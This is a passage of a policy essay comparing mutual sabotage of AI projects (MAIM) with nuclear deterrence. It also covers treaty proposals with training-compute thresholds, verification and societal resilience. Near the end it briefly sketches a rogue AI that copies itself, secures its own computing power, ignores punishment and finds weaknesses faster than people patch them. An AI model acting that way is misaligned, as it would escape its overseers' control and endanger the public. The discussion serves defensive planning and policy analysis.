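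Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of punishing an attacker, whereas MAIM relies mostly on the threat of making a project fail. David Abecassis, in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), doubts that sabotage can do this reliably. Developers can restore a damaged model from an earlier saved version. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have reached. In war games Abecassis has seen, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed both projects without stopping either.

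A project that needs 24 months of work would still finish after 42 months if an attack destroyed three months' worth of progress every six months. To stop the project permanently, each attack would have to destroy all the progress made since the last one. A delay could be valuable if researchers used it to make AI safer, but it would not remove the temptation to race.

As the RAND analysts Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argue in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a state that gives up its project also loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it may as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that the threat would still help, because it could steer a determined state towards less dangerous methods and make it spend money on protection that it would otherwise spend on research. That is reasonable, but it means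 MAIM might only slow the states it most needs to deter.

### Testing MAIM against nuclear deterrence

In the Cold War, governments could count missile silos by satellite. Satellites can also find large data centres, but Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that a breakthrough may come from better algorithms, which don't show up in satellite images. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials in January 2025 with its R1 model, which it had developed for much less than leading American models cost.

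Governments could easily attack the wrong project. Suppose one of 21 large projects is a bid for dominance, and spies have a 90 per cent chance of recognising it and a 5 per cent chance of mistaking each of the 20 harmless projects for such a bid. On average they would raise 0.9 correct alarms and one false alarm, so more than half of their alarms would be wrong.

It is also hard to say what should trigger an attack, because AI improves in small steps, without an event as unmistakable as a missile launch. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest drawing the line at fully autonomous AI research, in which a large fleet of AI systems designs its successors. MIRI objects that this is as late as anyone could react, and that the last stage might go too fast for a response. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections have that stage taking months or years, and that vague lines can deter too. For example,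 nobody has tested how destructive a cyberattack on American infrastructure would have to be to provoke a nuclear response.

Deterrence can tolerate some vagueness. But while a government can easily avoid attacking a power grid, an AI company moves toward autonomous research through its ordinary work. Amodei says AI has already begun to speed up the development of its successors, and it would be hard to tell when that help had become autonomous research.

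Wildeford and Delaney add in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that a state may not be able to tell who attacked it. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM doesn't depend on attribution, because anyone who expects a project to be sabotaged has less reason to start it, whoever the saboteur is. This is true of the threat, but after an actual attack, a government that has lost a data centre will look for someone to blame and might retaliate against the wrong country.

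The deepest difference is that nuclear powers could wait, because they could still retaliate after an attack, while a state relying on MAIM has to act before its rival succeeds. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, says this reverses Cold War logic. He also doubts that either country could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM is pre-emption and think critics wrongly judge it by the standards of retaliation. But pre-emption brings back the problem of the two gunmen, who each do better by shooting early.

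*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) expresses the contrast as a formula. A nuclear first strike pays only if the value of winning exceeds

(*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*) / *π*,

where *π* is the chance of disarming the enemy, *D* the cost of a nuclear war and *I* the cost of making the attempt. If *D* is 1,000 and *I* is 10, the prize must be worth more than 9,100 when *π* is 10 per cent, but only about 122 when *π* is 90 per cent. Secure retaliation keeps *π* low, so a more destructive war makes attacking less attractive.

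The paper assumes that the loser of an AI race can't retaliate, and that everyone suffers if the winner loses control of its system. Under these assumptions, the prospect of disaster deters a country from racing much less, because staying out of the race doesn't protect it. The first assumption may be too strong. Wildeford and Delaney think a country that fell behind could probably still protect its nuclear weapons, and might steal the leader's model.

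*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that MAIM also requires AI projects to be secure enough to keep out terrorists and criminals, but not so secure that rival governments can't watch and sabotage them. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if better security made secret sabotage impossible, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, which would be dangerously unstable.

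Hendrycks and Khoja say that critics are mostly describing dangers of any race to superintelligence, and to a large extent this is true. Governments might attack each other's AI projects even if no one had named the practice, and talking in advance about what would provoke an attack could prevent a mistake. But such talks, and inspections, would be worth having without a standing threat of sabotage, and that threat looks much less stable than nuclear deterrence.

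### An agency or a treaty for AI

Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at making advanced chips or gathering them in data centres. This would prevent advanced AI development altogether, an approach closer to international control than to nuclear deterrence.

The mildest proposal is an agency for AI like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which Altman and others promoted in 2023. In *Going Nuclear?*, Backovsky and Bryson defend the idea against the objection that inspectors can't find something digital. They point out that computing takes space, energy and physical chips, and that the United States already restricts exports of the best chips. They admire the IAEA for combining technical skill with political independence. In 2003 its director told the Security Council that inspectors had found no weapons of mass destruction in Iraq, contradicting the United States. The Global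 Partnership on AI, a group of 29 governments, has no such role, and its terms bar it from working on national defence.

But the IAEA mostly inspects countries without nuclear weapons. An AI agency that did not inspect the countries leading in AI would miss the systems that worry people most, so its members would have to accept more inspection than most of the IAEA's most powerful members ever have.

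Some researchers have therefore gone back to the more ambitious plans of 1946, as Hatz notes. Others have proposed "Chips for Peace", named after President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" programme. Under this proposal, member states would regulate their own most advanced AI, share the benefits, and deny chips to countries that refused to join.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition that postponed superintelligence, possibly for decades, until researchers knew how to build it safely. They estimate that an American pause alone would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up.

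The treaty would limit training by counting FLOP, the individual calculations that the chips perform:

- **Below 10²² FLOP.** Anyone could train a model without asking.
- **From 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP.** Developers would need approval, and inspectors would watch.
- **Above 10²⁴ FLOP.** Nobody could train a new model, though people could go on using existing ones.

Under the proposal, nobody could keep more than 16 H100s, a common type of AI chip, or their equivalent outside a monitored site. Sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each performs 5 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, a hidden cluster of 16 could pass the approval threshold of 10²² FLOP in about two weeks, but would need about four years to reach the ban threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP.

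This borrows the best idea in the Acheson–Lilienthal plan. An inspector who finds a large unregistered cluster doesn't have to work out what it is for, because its existence is a violation. However, companies would keep their chips at monitored sites, so inspectors there would still have to tell permitted from forbidden work. Scher and colleagues hope that tamper-resistant devices on the chips will eventually do much of this checking. Until then, inspectors would need constant physical access. The consultants of 1946 had similar hopes for denatured fuel, but those hopes were not met.

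### Chips as uranium

Hendrycks and colleagues also compare AI chips with uranium. Both are physical and scarce, and a government that controls them can make a dangerous project much harder. The comparison works less well once someone has used the chips to train a model, because the model's weights are a file of numbers that a thief can copy without taking the original.

| | Enriched uranium | AI chips | Model weights |
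|---|---|---|---|
| Can a thief copy it? | No | No | Yes, any number of times |
| How much does a dangerous project need? | An amount set mainly by physics and bomb design | Less as methods improve | One copy, and chips to run it |
| What can an inspector look for? | Radiation and enrichment plants | Factories, shipments and power use | Very little |

Chip controls can prevent someone from training a new model, but they do much less to restrict a model that already exists. They also weaken over time. If researchers cut the computing needed for a given result by two-thirds every year, then after four years a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve what took 81 times as much at the start.

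Scher and colleagues would answer this by restricting research as well. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, few enough for governments to monitor through interviews, spies and whistleblowers. Such monitoring would be much more intrusive than Szilard's attempts to delay papers, and would last far longer. A researcher could also leave the country with a good idea in her head.

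They admit that governments don't yet have the will to sign such a treaty. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses game theory to ask when states would want a moratorium out of self-interest alone. A simple case shows what the answer depends on. Suppose both powers have paused, and one is thinking of breaking away. Let *r* be the chance that superintelligence ends in ruin, *L* the loss from ruin and *W* the gain from winning. Breaking away is a bad bet if

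*rL* > (1 − *r*)*W*.

If *r* is 50 per cent, keeping the pause is the better choice as long as ruin would be worse than victory would be good. If *r* is 10 per cent, ruin would have to be more than nine times as bad as victory would be good. A government that accepts the gloomier experts' estimates should therefore want to keep the pause even if it could cheat without being caught. A government that thinks the danger is slight will want to cheat, so the treaty will need inspectors to stop it. This makes the disagreement among AI experts about the risk a practical obstacle to a treaty as well as a scientific problem.

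### Whether anyone could verify an agreement

In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), Mauricio Baker looked at how inspectors had checked three kinds of nuclear agreement. He concluded that, with preparation, governments could make AI treaties about as manageable to verify, at least for systems that need thousands of specialised chips. They would need an affordable way to check what chips are doing without revealing the owner's secrets. They would also need to set up an inspection system early, even an incomplete one, so that they could close its gaps quickly once they wanted an agreement.

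Fujimoto and Benz are less hopeful. Nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that other experts can repeat, and nobody has an equivalent that shows whether an AI system will do harm. Methods for reading a model's inner workings are too immature to settle a dispute between governments. This is a serious problem for a treaty that limits AI capabilities, but less so for Baker's approach, which mostly involves checking hardware and how people use it. The drawback of his approach is that the amount of computing is only a rough guide to danger, particularly since developers can make a model much more capable after its main training.

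Inspections could also reveal information that a rival could use to do harm. The consultants' 1946 plan would have revealed the locations of Soviet plants to American bombers, and an inspector in a data centre might learn how to sabotage it or steal a model. AI Frontiers makes a similar point about spying, which can help a government catch up with a rival as well as monitor it. Checks that protect secrets would reduce this problem, so Baker was right to put them first.

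Until such methods exist, governments can try confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness without limiting what anyone builds. Fujimoto and Benz point to their use throughout the Cold War. The AI hotline between the United States and China is one such measure. Like the 1963 hotline, it could prevent an accident from being mistaken for an attack. The two governments are also holding a dialogue on AI, but neither has agreed to limit development. The White House accord of September 2026 is a voluntary arrangement between the American government and American companies, so China cannot rely on it. Stronger outside checks on AI at home could still give the United States something to offer in later negotiations.

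### What shielding against AI would mean

Shielding would make society harder to damage when someone misuses AI or a system gets out of control. It covers finding software flaws before attackers do, stopping new diseases from spreading, and keeping hospitals and power supplies running when computers fail. Hendrycks and colleagues think attackers have the advantage in both cyberwarfare and biology, so they put more weight on keeping dangerous AI out of attackers' hands.

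Software has a great advantage over a city, because a repair, called a patch, can protect millions of machines at almost no extra cost once someone has written it. AI can help write patches. In August 2025 DARPA, the US military's research agency, finished a competition between automated systems that searched widely used software for planted flaws. The finalists found 54 of these flaws and patched 43, at an average cost of about $152 a task. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted.

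But some machines never get the patch. Attackers can also compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw, much as the Soviets compared editions of Smyth's report. And defenders usually miss some flaws, just as missile defences usually miss some missiles. A defender who fixes 99 per cent of 1,000 flaws still leaves ten.

Whether that matters depends on how much damage one successful attack can do. Most computer break-ins are more like the V-1s that reached London than like an atomic bomb, because the victim can recover and fix the security flaw. But if an attacker steals the weights of a dangerous model, nobody can get every copy back.

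Biological defence can succeed even when it is far from perfect. A disease spreads like a chain reaction, so it grows only if each case causes more than one other. If each infected person infects three others, a single case leads to about 59,000 new infections in the tenth round. Masks, clean air and vaccines that together prevent 70 per cent of infections reduce that three to an average of 0.9, and the outbreak dies out. With a missile defence that stopped 70 per cent of a large attack, dozens of cities would still be destroyed. The hard part of biological defence is having the protections ready before a fast disease has spread widely. They would also do little against a poison or a germ that doesn't pass between people.

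Governments have not consistently paid for this. In August 2025 the US health department cancelled 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million, although scientists can design such vaccines for a new virus very quickly. In October 2025 the OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls OpenAI, promised $25 billion for health and "AI resilience", but did not say how much each would get. Even a small share of that would be a large sum for resilience, if the foundation spends it.

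RAND analysts have argued for shielding on a national scale. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) argues that the United States should prepare to safely withstand the arrival of very advanced AI, whoever develops it first. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that matches people at most mental tasks. A July 2026 RAND report adds that even a small advantage in resilience could help a country that lost the race to advanced AI pull ahead later.

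This advice partly conflicts with MAIM. Mazarr would hide, disperse and harden AI facilities so that nobody could gain by attacking them, while Hendrycks and Khoja think that hardening could look like a bid for dominance. Brennan and his colleagues had much the same disagreement about missile defence. But most shielding doesn't raise this problem. A Chinese government has little reason to fear American hospitals that can work without computers, or better masks for Americans. Protecting people and public services first would avoid much of the danger, as fallout shelters did in the Cold War.

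It is much less clear what would protect people from an AI system beyond human control. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) argues that deterrence may fail because such a system might not care about punishment, and that sanctions or even force may have little effect once it can copy itself and secure its own computing power. Defenders also discuss their methods in public, and AI developers train new systems on those discussions. The paper recommends studying rogue AI on a machine with no network connection and keeping more of the defences secret.

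Patches and vaccines would still make such a system's work harder, but it could look for new weaknesses faster than people repair them. The system would need chips and electricity, and switching those off could stop it if someone acted early enough, but governments would first have to know where the chips were. The registers and inspections proposed for a treaty would therefore also be useful for defence, even if the treaty failed.
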